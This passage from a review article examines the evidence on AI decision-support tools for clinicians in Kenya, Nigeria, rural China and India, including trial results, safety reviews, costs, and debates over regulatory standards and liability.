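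Part of the difficulty is that many primary care patients have illnesses that go away by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Someone with a cold recovers whether the clinician's reasoning was good or bad, so better decisions may barely change the average outcome.

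### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The panel of family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for completeness. All three results are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the improvement disappears for most of the decisions that the researchers could check against a fixed rule. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and correct antibiotic use was no more common (42% against 46%). New diagnoses of high blood pressure, diagnoses of malnutrition in children and the use of malaria drugs didn't differ detectably either. Some of these groups were small, with only 315 feverish patients in all, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. Still, gains as large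 as those the reviewers saw in the notes should have produced clearer differences.

GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient to run. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), which would more than cover that cost, but the researchers only thought of this analysis after the trial. The four cents also exclude the cost of developing and maintaining the software, training staff and running an electronic record, which a clinic that still uses paper would first have to set up.

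The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. It judged the tool's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians ignored the advice altogether in only 232 responses, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of it. The trial doesn't show why they so often followed only part of the advice. A patient might be unable to pay for a test, or the waiting room might be full, and the panel wouldn't necessarily know this from the records. Advice can also be sound without being useful. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half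 the time, though they are seldom wrong.

Whatever the reasons, these figures weaken the claim that clinicians can use a tool's good answers. They also suggest that blind trust in the tool wasn't the main danger in these clinics.

### A second examination of the same patients in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a 2026 study by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, avoided relying on notes alone by having a doctor also see every patient. The study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma and are sometimes the only staff at a rural health post.

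Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The record system sent the plan to a language model, which gave feedback, and the health worker could revise the plan. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry. It was a small model released in September 2024, and today's models are far better.

An on-site physician then examined the patient afresh and provided the actual treatment. Patients with relevant symptoms were offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if no one had ordered them. Finally, the physician compared the health worker's two plans, which were not labelled as before or after the feedback. A software fault showed the plans in a fixed order for the first few weeks, so the researchers used only the ratings for later patients.

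The same health worker wrote both plans for the same patient within minutes, so any difference between them comes from the feedback. But nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study can't show whether the feedback would have helped patients recover faster.

The health workers liked the feedback. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%, and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians saw much less improvement:

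- They found at least one treatment error in 64% of the original plans. The feedback lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- Necessary medicines were missing from 38% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by 2.5 points. It lowered the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points, from 41%.
- It had no detectable effect on missing or wrong diagnoses.
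- The number of tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

The physicians thought the two plans equally harmful for about half of the patients. The feedback seemed to remove a few of the worst plans, but the evidence is borderline.

The laboratory results are a check that doesn't depend on opinion. This table shows which patients the health workers wanted to test before and after the feedback. Patients without relevant symptoms count as not having the condition.

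| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, test ordered before feedback | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Of these, test ordered after feedback | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Patients without the condition | 560 | 339 | 400 |
| Of these, test ordered before feedback | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Of these, test ordered after feedback | 278 | 38 | 60 |

Health workers ordered the right test for 19 of the 79 cases before the feedback and for 20 afterwards. After the feedback, they ordered 22 fewer unnecessary malaria tests but 36 more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The tests cost little (about 50 US cents for the urine test), so the extra ones might be worthwhile if they caught more disease, but here they caught almost none.

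In the malaria case that dropped out, the model had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drugs, so the plan got worse even though the advice was correct.

The on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they ordered the anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who had anaemia. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* that the study took place outside the malaria season, that its health workers were better trained than most, and that the workers knew nobody would act on their plans. All three could have affected how much the feedback helped.

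### Good advice, bad advice and the health worker as a filter

People often defend imperfect tools by saying that clinicians will ignore bad advice. To test this, the researchers in the Nigerian study used a newer model, GPT-5, to sort each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or take it further away.

The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away and 12% would have done neither. Health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Choosing at random would have given 53%, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking helpful suggestions.

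They did best with general advice for the patient, where 75% of the suggestions they adopted agreed with the physician. For laboratory tests the figure was 43%, hardly better than chance. This fits the idea that people can only judge advice on matters they already understand, which is a problem for tools meant to supply missing diagnostic knowledge.

The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the model's feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. Improving the model so that it gives bad advice less often is probably more reliable than asking health workers to be more sceptical.

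### What reviewers of notes can't see

The Nigerian researchers also asked academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano to review the plans for 59 patients. Two reviewers looked at each case without meeting the patient. The reviewers were much more impressed by the feedback than the on-site physicians were.

| Same 59 patients | Error in the original plan | Change after the feedback |
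|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers | 63% | 16 points lower (a clear improvement) |
| On-site physicians | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

The 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans. The comparison between the two sets of judges is still fair, since both rated the same plans.

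A manual check suggested that much of the disagreement between the academics and the on-site physicians concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often recommended treatment for them, although its instructions called high blood pressure a low priority. The academics valued this advice more, perhaps because they had more training and were considering the risk of a stroke in ten years' time. The on-site physicians may have thought that a patient who came about a painful knee wouldn't take blood pressure tablets for life. Both views are reasonable, so the disagreement doesn't show that the on-site physicians were right.

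The academics also had the physician's notes and the laboratory results, so they knew far more than reviewers usually do. In the Kenyan studies, reviewers judged the quality of a visit mainly from the treating clinician's notes. If a clinician doesn't notice that a child is breathing fast, neither the reviewer nor the language model finds a problem in the note. A reviewer and a tool that both check whether a note is consistent will tend to agree, even when both are wrong about the patient.

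In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the notes that reviewers graded. A note containing the model's wording will look thorough whether or not the clinician did anything differently. Written plans can also differ from the care patients receive, as with the know-do gap.

The Kenyan gains are still at least partly real. Reviewers saw fewer wrong main diagnoses as well as fewer omissions, and better prompts to check vital signs probably helped some patients. But the reduction in errors in the written records is best read as an upper estimate of the reduction in errors of care. Read this way, the 16% fewer diagnostic errors in Kenya and the near-zero effect on diagnosis in Nigeria are less contradictory than they look, especially since the model used in Nigeria was weaker and its users, unlike those in Kenya, did not get weeks of coaching.

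Sending standardized patients to clinicians with and without AI Consult would be a good way to settle the matter, but neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian researchers did so. Detecting a change in correct treatment takes hundreds or low thousands of visits, far fewer than detecting a change in deaths.

### When the notes are the tool's only information

The vignette surveys showed that weak clinicians collect little information. To test how much this matters for a tool that reads their notes, Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the same instructions and the health worker's diagnosis and plan, but replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's.

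The model's suggestions about laboratory tests improved, as the number per patient that agreed with the physician rose from 0.37 to 0.47 and the number that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. There was no clear change for prescriptions or general advice, and the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

So poor notes explain some of the disappointing result, but not most of it. The model and its instructions must explain part of the rest, and the physicians' notes may explain another part, since they were probably incomplete too. Experienced doctors often base decisions on things they don't write down, such as how ill a child looks. A newer model would presumably make better use of the same notes.

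The two tools also give feedback at different stages of the consultation. The Nigerian model received the record only after the health worker had settled on a plan, so acting on any further questions it suggested meant reopening a finished consultation. AI Consult comments on the complaint and vital signs before the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. That is a better time to catch a missing measurement, and it may partly explain the fall in history-taking errors in Kenya.

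### Rule-based tools for sick children

Older decision support, such as the tablet program for sick children in Burkina Faso, prompts clinicians for specific information, so they can't easily skip measuring the breathing rate.

ePOCT+, a more recent program of this kind, combines the questions with simple tests at the clinic. In a cluster-randomized trial in Tanzania, clinicians who used it prescribed far fewer antibiotics to sick children than clinicians who didn't, and the children recovered about as often. AI Consult left antibiotic prescribing for fever almost unchanged. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ePOCT+ came with extra tests and had cutting antibiotic use as a main goal, whereas AI Consult covers every patient who walks in.

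In 2019 and 2020, before it had a language model, Penda added simple decision trees for some common conditions to its records. Korom and colleagues report that within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from about 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. There was no comparison group, and Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise can't all be credited to the decision trees. But for a short list of common illnesses with clear guidelines, a cheap program with a fixed set of questions may do as much as a language model, and it can work without an internet connection.

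The decision trees covered only some conditions. Penda found that its clinicians still had wide gaps in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment for the others, so it turned to a language model. A clinic could use both, with fixed questions for sick children and a language model checking everything else. But the clinician would spend more time at the screen, which in a busy clinic leaves less time with the patient.

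## Records and interviews from tools in daily use

Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya used AI Consult for more than a year before the randomized trial began. Computer records from that period show how often they asked for advice, and doctors who later read the records could count the tool's errors. Interviews help explain why clinicians use a tool or ignore it.

These records and interviews can't show whether the tool's advice improved patients' health, because the advice wasn't randomly assigned. Clinicians said they used the tool for harder cases, so those patients might have recovered more slowly than others even if the advice always helped.

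### When clinicians had to ask

In the first version of AI Consult, a clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the patient's record and picked a long review, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 258,106 visits from February to September 2024. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Clinicians asked for the summary in 61% of requests and the long review in 15%.

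The researchers also held interviews and group discussions with 42 staff, most of them clinical officers, from eight of the 16 clinics. Seven said they had been sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the tool might replace them. They came to trust it after repeated training and encouragement from colleagues.

Clinicians might not press the button for advice if a case seemed familiar after the first few questions. Six interviewees used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made.

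Clinicians can't always tell which cases they are likely to get wrong, so they can't safely save time by asking for help only with the hard ones. A clinician who mistakes a child's pneumonia for a cold thinks the case is easy and has no reason to ask. Obong'o and colleagues attribute some of these failures to ask to overconfidence, and they recommend tools that work without a request. Korom and colleagues describe the second version of Penda's tool, which checks the notes automatically.

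The clinicians' overconfidence is inferred from interviews. Confirming it would require reviewing the visits in which they didn't ask the tool and comparing the errors in them with those in other visits.

Thirteen interviewees said the tool had cut the time they spent getting second opinions from colleagues, and one said they no longer had to walk from room to room. Nine thought it might lengthen consultations. Where the tool replaces a colleague, its benefit is only the difference between the two sources of advice, which may be small, so a clinical officer who works alone has more to gain.

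Clinicians gave 31% of the answers a thumbs up or down, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Such ratings are a poor guide to safety, since doctors who reviewed the tool's advice from the same year found potentially harmful recommendations in one answer out of 13.

### A safety review of 1,469 consultations

For that review, Agweyu and colleagues drew a random sample, balanced by age, from the consultations between July and September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the long review. Thirty Kenyan doctors, recruited by Penda through a public advertisement, read the clinician's first notes, the tool's first answer and the final notes. One doctor read each record, and a second independently read a tenth of the records.

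| What the reviewers found | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Advice fully or mostly in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Strong reasoning about possible diagnoses in the advice | 1,220 | 83% |
| Invented or clinically inaccurate content in the advice | 50 | 3.4% |
| Potentially harmful recommendation in the advice | 115 | 7.8% |
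| No change to the notes because of the advice | 917 | 62% |
| Risk in the first notes that the advice removed or reduced | 118 | 8.0% |
| Harmful advice in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |

The tool could help with problems the clinician hadn't considered. For a 25-year-old woman with a cold, it pointed out signs of anaemia in her blood count, and the clinician added this to the notes. It also made serious omissions, such as not suggesting a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. It invented details too, in one case reading "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

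The 99% agreement with guidelines is less reassuring than it looks, because an answer can recommend several correct things and one dangerous one. Only 14 answers were not rated fully or mostly in line with guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful answers must have been rated that way.

The 7.8% is the share of answers with at least one harmful recommendation. *IyàwóBench* cites it as the share of the tool's recommendations that were harmful, which must be lower, since most answers contained several recommendations. The reviewers classed 37 of the 115 answers as major concerns and 78 as minor, and one reviewer was responsible for 10 of the 37. The sample came only from the long review, which gives more advice than the summary that clinicians usually chose, and so has more chances to include a harmful recommendation.

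Sivanathan and colleagues cite the same review as evidence that a high average can hide rare but serious harm. That is a fair reading, but the tool's advice was dangerous much less often than the clinicians' plans it commented on. Reviewers had concerns about 37% of the clinicians' first notes, and rated the potential harm as severe or life-threatening in 9% of all the records.

Agweyu and colleagues were most worried by how clinicians used the advice. They calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases) but only 22% of the beneficial advice (118 of the 547 cases with a safety concern in the first notes). This seems to suggest that clinicians are more likely to follow bad advice than good.

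Part of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers audited the cases of major concern, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. If the clinician then changed nothing, the harmful plan would remain in the final notes and the clinician could count as having followed the tool, whereas a clinician who changed nothing after good advice would count as having ignored it. Since most clinicians changed nothing, this could make harmful advice look more influential than it was. Endorsing a wrong plan can still do harm, because the clinician may then not reconsider it.

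The more common problem was clinicians ignoring the tool's advice. In 420 records, the clinician stuck with a potentially harmful plan, and in 362 of those the tool had offered helpful guidance.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients injured by the harmful advice. That advice reached the final notes in only 67 cases, so finding no injuries is statistically consistent with a true injury rate of up to about 4%. The team could also have missed patients who got worse and went to another clinic.

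The review describes a tool that Penda has since replaced. The first version had no Kenyan guidelines built in, but the instructions for the second version summarise them.

### "Brilliant Doctor" in rural Beijing

In early 2019, the 18 public clinics of Pinggu, a rural area of Beijing, received an AI system called Brilliant Doctor. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues visited six of the clinics that summer, watched clinicians work for ten days and interviewed 22 of them. The researchers had no link to the company that made the system or the agency that chose it.

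Brilliant Doctor appeared beside the patient's electronic record and listed possible diagnoses, each with a percentage, along with tests and drugs. Clinicians could type notes as usual, and the list would change as they typed, or they could click through about 50 screening questions, and the system would fill in the record.

Clinicians rarely used the AI decision support system. A doctor typically saw about 75 patients a day and spent two to four minutes on each, while other patients often crowded into the room and interrupted. The system was designed for consultations that follow the textbook order, which Wang and colleagues estimate would take at least ten minutes each. When clinicians did use the system, they typed notes instead of answering its questions, which took too long.

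The clinicians agreed that the questions were good but skipped them for lack of time, which software that supplies knowledge can't fix. In the Indian villages, by contrast, clinicians spent only a fraction of their working day with patients and still asked few questions.

Clinicians also estimated that about 80% of visits were for a repeat prescription or a referral to hospital. These patients didn't need a new diagnosis, so clinicians used a saved template instead. Diagnostic advice would therefore have been relevant in roughly one visit in five.

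Doctors could often make little use of the tool's answer even when it was correct. None of the clinics had a CT scanner. Regulations limited which drugs the clinics could stock, so doctors kept handwritten lists of those available that week. Doctors also lacked the authority to diagnose some conditions. A doctor who suspected hypertension could record only high blood pressure and the need for further examination, and then had to refer the patient.

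All 22 clinicians interviewed about Brilliant Doctor were nevertheless positive about the future of such systems. They may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues, since only six of the 18 clinics agreed to take part and the heads of those clinics helped recruit the interviewees. The study is seven years old, and a language model that reads ordinary notes would fit a short visit better than a list of 50 questions. Baidu, the company behind ERNIE Bot, bought Brilliant Doctor shortly after the fieldwork.

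### Language in India

PATH describes SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot that its developers hope will support more than a million community health workers in India. These workers look after about 25 million pregnant women in rural areas. The chatbot is meant to use maternal health guidelines to answer questions in Hindi and Telugu about conditions such as anaemia and high blood pressure.

The developers began by asking Indian clinicians to score the tool's answers in English. The answers were mostly accurate, but the test left out speech recognition, the step most likely to fail. Health workers mix languages, as in "blood pressure low hai" ("blood pressure is low"), and the software often gets such phrases wrong, especially in a noisy clinic. PATH also cites tests in which GPT-4o and similar models scored 12 to 20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages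 than in English. The Rwandan study found a much smaller drop in Kinyarwanda, but linguists had corrected the transcripts first.

### Limits that knowledge doesn't remove

Penda's clinics are much better equipped than most clinics in under-resourced areas, with computers, laboratories, regular staff training and a good supply of drugs. Their clinicians still complained that the connection failed or the system froze while they waited for advice.

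The clinicians also said that the tool sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs don't usually do. Yet in the safety review, only seven of 1,469 answers failed to suit the patient's circumstances. These findings are compatible because the clinicians knew what was in the pharmacy, while a reviewer who saw only the notes usually had little to object to. In 78% of the records, the notes mentioned no constraint that the advice had to take into account.

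Aletheia, a laptop system that Walusimbi and colleagues built in Uganda, avoids the problem of poor internet connections by running entirely offline after a single download. It needs only about 2 GB of disk space and 8 GB of memory. Its developers wrote ordinary code to block requests for drug doses before they reach the model, because a small model might give a dangerous dose even if instructed not to.

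Working offline has costs of its own:

- Three of its slow steps, such as listing diagnoses or suggesting tests, would take two to three minutes together, and the developers say that a clinical officer in their district may have less than five minutes per patient. The software can save finished cases so that a clinician can look up a similar one without waiting.
- The developers haven't built a way to update the model, so its advice will fall behind when guidelines change.
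- Aletheia never sends its records anywhere. This protects patients' privacy, but outside reviewers couldn't study its errors as they did Penda's without visiting each laptop.

Neither a reliable connection nor the ability to work offline is enough to make a tool useful. Brilliant Doctor also ran without the internet, because the Pinggu clinics kept their record systems disconnected for security, but clinicians hardly used it.

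Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for the model itself. In the safety review, the model cost about half a US cent per consultation. The second version cost four cents per patient, so a typical Penda clinic, with about 2,000 visits a month, would pay roughly $80 a month. Agweyu and colleagues point out that people in low-resource settings are willing to pay 20 to 50 cents for a rapid malaria test. But unlike a printed guideline, the model is an ongoing expense for the clinic.

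A clinic that uses a model over the internet also depends on whoever runs it. Penda buys its record system from an Indian company and its model from OpenAI in the United States. Either could raise its prices or withdraw its product. Agweyu and colleagues warn that companies often update their models, which can change how well a tool works without anyone at the clinic noticing. They want health systems to keep monitoring such tools after introducing them, as regulators do with new drugs. But they doubt that developers will accept the extra work unless the law requires it.

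Clinicians who have come to rely on a tool can also lose it suddenly if its supplier fails. Babylon, a British digital health company, ended its service in Rwanda in 2023 after collapsing financially, according to *IyàwóBench*.

### Programmes under way

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to a programme that aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The pilot starts in Rwanda, and HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

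The sum comes to $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's rates, the model would cost a clinic about $1,000 a year, so most of the budget could go to equipment, training and records. OpenAI gives no breakdown, and some of the commitment is in technology rather than cash.

OpenAI plans to supply diagnostic knowledge, but it emphasises helping health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on administration. It promises to measure success by what improves care for patients and health workers, though it doesn't name a specific outcome. Without comparison clinics that start later or don't use the tools, the programme would mostly produce the kind of records Penda already has, but from many more places.

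By July 2026 the programme still seemed to be at an early stage. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) describes it as a pilot with plans to deploy tools in 1,000 clinics, and reports no results. The Gates Foundation has also pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for a centre in Rwanda that helps put AI projects into wider use.

These programmes are starting while other health funding shrinks. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced theirs about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI can't make up for the billions that governments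 have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Software that recognises malaria won't help a clinic treat more patients correctly if the clinic loses its supply of malaria drugs.

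## The dispute over what standard a tool must meet

Before clinics adopt an AI decision support tool, a health ministry has to decide how good it must be. People who disagree about this often make different comparisons. Some ask whether patients do better with the tool than with the care they get now, while others ask whether a rich country would accept the tool for its own patients.

A tool can improve on current care and still fall short of a rich country's standard. Suppose clinicians in a district diagnose 60% of cases correctly, the average in the African vignette surveys. With the tool they reach 70%, but a rich country would insist on 85%. (The last two figures are invented.)

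Comparing a tool with current care can be a strict test, because it evaluates clinicians using the tool rather than the model alone. A model that beats local doctors on written cases can still fail. In the Kenyan trial, the benefit to patients was too uncertain to establish, and in Nigeria, the on-site physicians saw almost no improvement in diagnosis.

### The case for comparing a tool with current care

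The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) makes this case. Each year, 8 million people in low- and middle-income countries die of conditions that timely, good care could treat. Training can't close the gap soon. Kenya has 240 radiologists and would need more than 5,000 to match the OECD average. New graduates also raise the average clinician's knowledge very slowly, as the African surveys showed.

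The Tony Blair Institute points out that doctors already judge treatments against the alternative. They give chemotherapy, which is toxic, because untreated cancer is worse. Regulators of new technology, however, tend to study the harm it might do and treat delay as harmless. They have a political incentive to do this, because people hold a government responsible for a patient injured by a new tool but rarely for one whose illness the old system missed.

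The Kenyan trial allows a rough estimate of the harm that delay might cause. Penda's clinics see about 365,000 patients a year. If the trial's best estimate is right, AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so a year without it would mean about 1,800 more failures. But the plausible range for the tool's effect runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A year's delay could mean anything from about 4,700 more failures to about 400 fewer, and most of these would be persistent symptoms rather than deaths.

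Refusing to approve a tool doesn't keep AI out of clinics. The Tony Blair Institute warns that patients and clinicians will use consumer chatbots anyway, with nobody monitoring the results. Some clinicians in the comparison group may already be asking ChatGPT, which changes what "current care" means.

Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, thinks that withholding generative AI from poorer countries' health systems will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment, provided the AI demonstrably outperforms the available alternatives. He co-founded ICTworks, a website about technology in these countries. His evidence is mostly about diagnostic accuracy, such as a Microsoft system that was four times as accurate as physicians. No trial has yet shown that a language model saves lives in an under-resourced clinic, so his condition isn't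 met for now.

The 8 million figure also overstates how many deaths software for clinicians could prevent. If the 60% share that the Kenyan trial team cites applies to these deaths, about 4.8 million of the people who died had reached the health system and 3.2 million had not. Some of those who reached it died because a drug or a surgeon was unavailable.

### The case for a rich country's standard

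Critics object that comparing a tool with current care treats scarcity as unavoidable. Paul Farmer, an American physician and anthropologist, spent decades fighting that assumption, which he called "socialization for scarcity" (Gupta and Koenig, 2022, *The power of one*). Farmer and his collaborators provided HIV drugs in Haiti and treated drug-resistant tuberculosis in Peru. In his view, poor care in Haiti is a reason to improve that care and can't justify giving Haitians a tool that Americans would reject.

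The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) warns of a two-tier system in which poor people could end up with language models while only wealthier people see health professionals. The warning applies most directly to chatbots for patients, because a patient whose clinician uses decision support still sees a clinician. But a ministry could also use decision support as a reason to staff a clinic with people who have less training.

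McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025), in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, apply Farmer's list of what good care requires: staff, stuff, space, systems and support. They argue that even an AI system that perfectly predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would save nobody in a hospital without antibiotics, fluids and monitoring equipment. The Tony Blair Institute cites an algorithm in San Diego that cut hospital deaths from sepsis by 17%. The two examples are compatible because hospitals in San Diego have the antibiotics needed to treat it. McCoy and colleagues report that more than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack even reliable electricity.

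They conclude that a health system should show lasting strength in all five areas before AI enters its strategic plans. That is hard to reconcile with their statements that they don't want to halt AI and that no single threshold of readiness fits every country. They also criticise American healthcare for its complexity and cost, so a strict reading of their test would keep AI out of American hospitals too. A more workable test is whether a clinic can act on the advice of the particular tool it is considering.

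African authors make similar arguments. Dahir and Muse (2026), in *Foundation first*, note that Somalia has a lively telecommunications sector but uneven electricity, primary care and routine health data. Okumu (2026), a Kenyan surgeon, takes a more mixed position in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. He thinks AI could help close the gap in primary care but warns against celebrating too early. He also denies that the problem is a lack of skill among African clinicians, a claim the vignette surveys at least partly contradict.

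A practical weakness of the rich-country standard is that rich countries haven't settled it. In September 2026, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published recommendations for a future framework in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. In 2024, WHO thought the chatbots of the time were unlikely to meet the rules on bias, transparency and explanation that the European Union and the United States were then proposing for medical devices. A poor country that insists on equal treatment may have to wait for rich countries to decide what their standard is.

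### Whether the alternative is nothing or more staff

Vota writes that the choice in many places is between AI-assisted care and no care. That can be true of a chatbot that patients use alone, but it is seldom true of decision support, which needs a health worker there to use it. In all the trials with real patients, the alternative to the tool was the same health worker without it.

Critics compare AI tools with a different alternative, spending the money on people and supplies. McCoy and colleagues argue that the money for one month's cloud computing could buy essential medicines instead. WHO adds that misguided investment in AI can divert money from proven treatments and increase the pressure on ministries to cut health spending.

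The model's cost only modestly supports the criticism. At Penda's rates, the model costs about $1,000 a year for a clinic with 2,000 visits a month. The same money would pay for five places on the West Bengal course, which improved care by about eight percentage points for $175 a person. The course could be the better buy for a small clinic, although it taught informal providers in India, who may gain more from teaching than Kenyan clinical officers would. Computers, records and training cost much more than the model, and a clinic needs them before the software is useful.

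OpenAI puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers. The $50 million for the Horizon 1000 programme comes to about $9 for each missing worker, so spending it on recruitment would hardly reduce the shortfall.

The political version of the charge is more serious. A minister who can point to a new AI programme may find it easier to put off hiring and paying clinicians, and that could cost far more than the software. The Tony Blair Institute cites community health workers, whose number has grown to more than 6 million since governments made them a priority in the 1970s, as evidence that health systems can take managed risks. Their growth also shows that governments can expand a workforce quickly when they choose to, which supports the critics.

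The two remedies are compatible. McCoy and colleagues suggest that funders match each dollar spent on AI with a proportional investment in the health system, though they don't specify the proportion. Farmer's own programmes seem to have done both rather than wait, since they took advanced drugs to very poor places and built up care around them.

### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

If a clinician follows a tool's bad advice and a patient is harmed, several parties can blame each other. WHO expects developers to shift liability to the companies and clinics that use their models. Those users may blame the data behind the model, and developers may claim that a regulator's approval ends their responsibility.

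The clinician is the easiest person to hold responsible. McCoy and colleagues worry that health workers will be held liable for tools they had little part in choosing. In South Africa, the managing director of a company called Genoa warned doctors in Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* that heavy use of AI could jeopardise clinical accountability.

Clinicians may also take a legal risk by ignoring the tool. Vota describes an experiment in which participants were 23% more likely to hold a radiologist legally liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Nobody knows whether a Kenyan court would reason this way, but AI Consult records its alerts, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial took no action on 23% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. The records of those alerts could become evidence against a clinical officer.

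For patients, the difficulty is getting compensation at all. Chris Zielinski, a reader who commented on Vota's article, asked how patients would get redress when AI makes the error, as they can when a doctor does. That comparison flatters the present system, since a villager whom an untrained provider misdiagnoses has little recourse now. A tool could even improve matters by bringing in a company that can afford to pay. WHO discusses three ways to help patients:

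- **A presumption of cause.** The patient shows that a company broke a relevant duty and that the AI probably contributed to the harm. The court then assumes that the breach caused it unless the company proves otherwise. The European Union considered this in a proposed directive.
- **Strict liability.** Developers and users of the model pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. WHO accepts that this could discourage the use of better models. A supplier that earns $1,000 a year from a clinic might simply leave.
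- **A no-fault fund.** Patients receive payment without proving anyone's fault, as some countries arrange for vaccine injuries.

The fund probably suits under-resourced areas best, because it doesn't require patients to go to court. A levy of one US cent per visit, a quarter of what AI Consult's model costs, would raise about $240 a year from a typical Penda clinic and $240,000 from 1,000 such clinics. Whether that would be enough depends on how often the tool injures people, which no study has measured well. Patients would also have to know that a model played a part in their care, and many won't unless the clinic tells them.

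Existing rules in Europe may also fail to cover harm to which AI contributed, and patients may struggle to prove fault, according to a policy brief summarised in Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026).

### What WHO and regulators ask for

WHO's recommendations for governments aren't binding, but they are fairly demanding:

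- Developers and providers must prove that a tool works as they claim. Regulators shouldn't assume that it is safe, or better than methods already in wide use.
- Evidence should come from randomized trials, as well as from tests on existing data.
- Clinics shouldn't experiment with unapproved decision support outside an authorised trial. Regulators may also allow supervised testing in real clinics.
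- Every tool must respect privacy, dignity and autonomy, however low its risk or large its benefit.
- Independent auditors should examine tools in large-scale use and publish how they affect different groups, for example by age or disability.

Under these recommendations, Penda would have needed approval or an authorised trial before its clinicians first used AI Consult, which they did more than a year before the randomized trial.

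WHO and the Tony Blair Institute disagree less than their tone suggests. The Institute says poorer places shouldn't have lower standards of safety or effectiveness, and it wants independent regulators. WHO wants proof that a new tool is better than current care. They differ over timing and trade-offs. The Institute would rely less on checks before approval and more on monitoring afterwards, while WHO won't let a large benefit excuse a breach of patients' rights.

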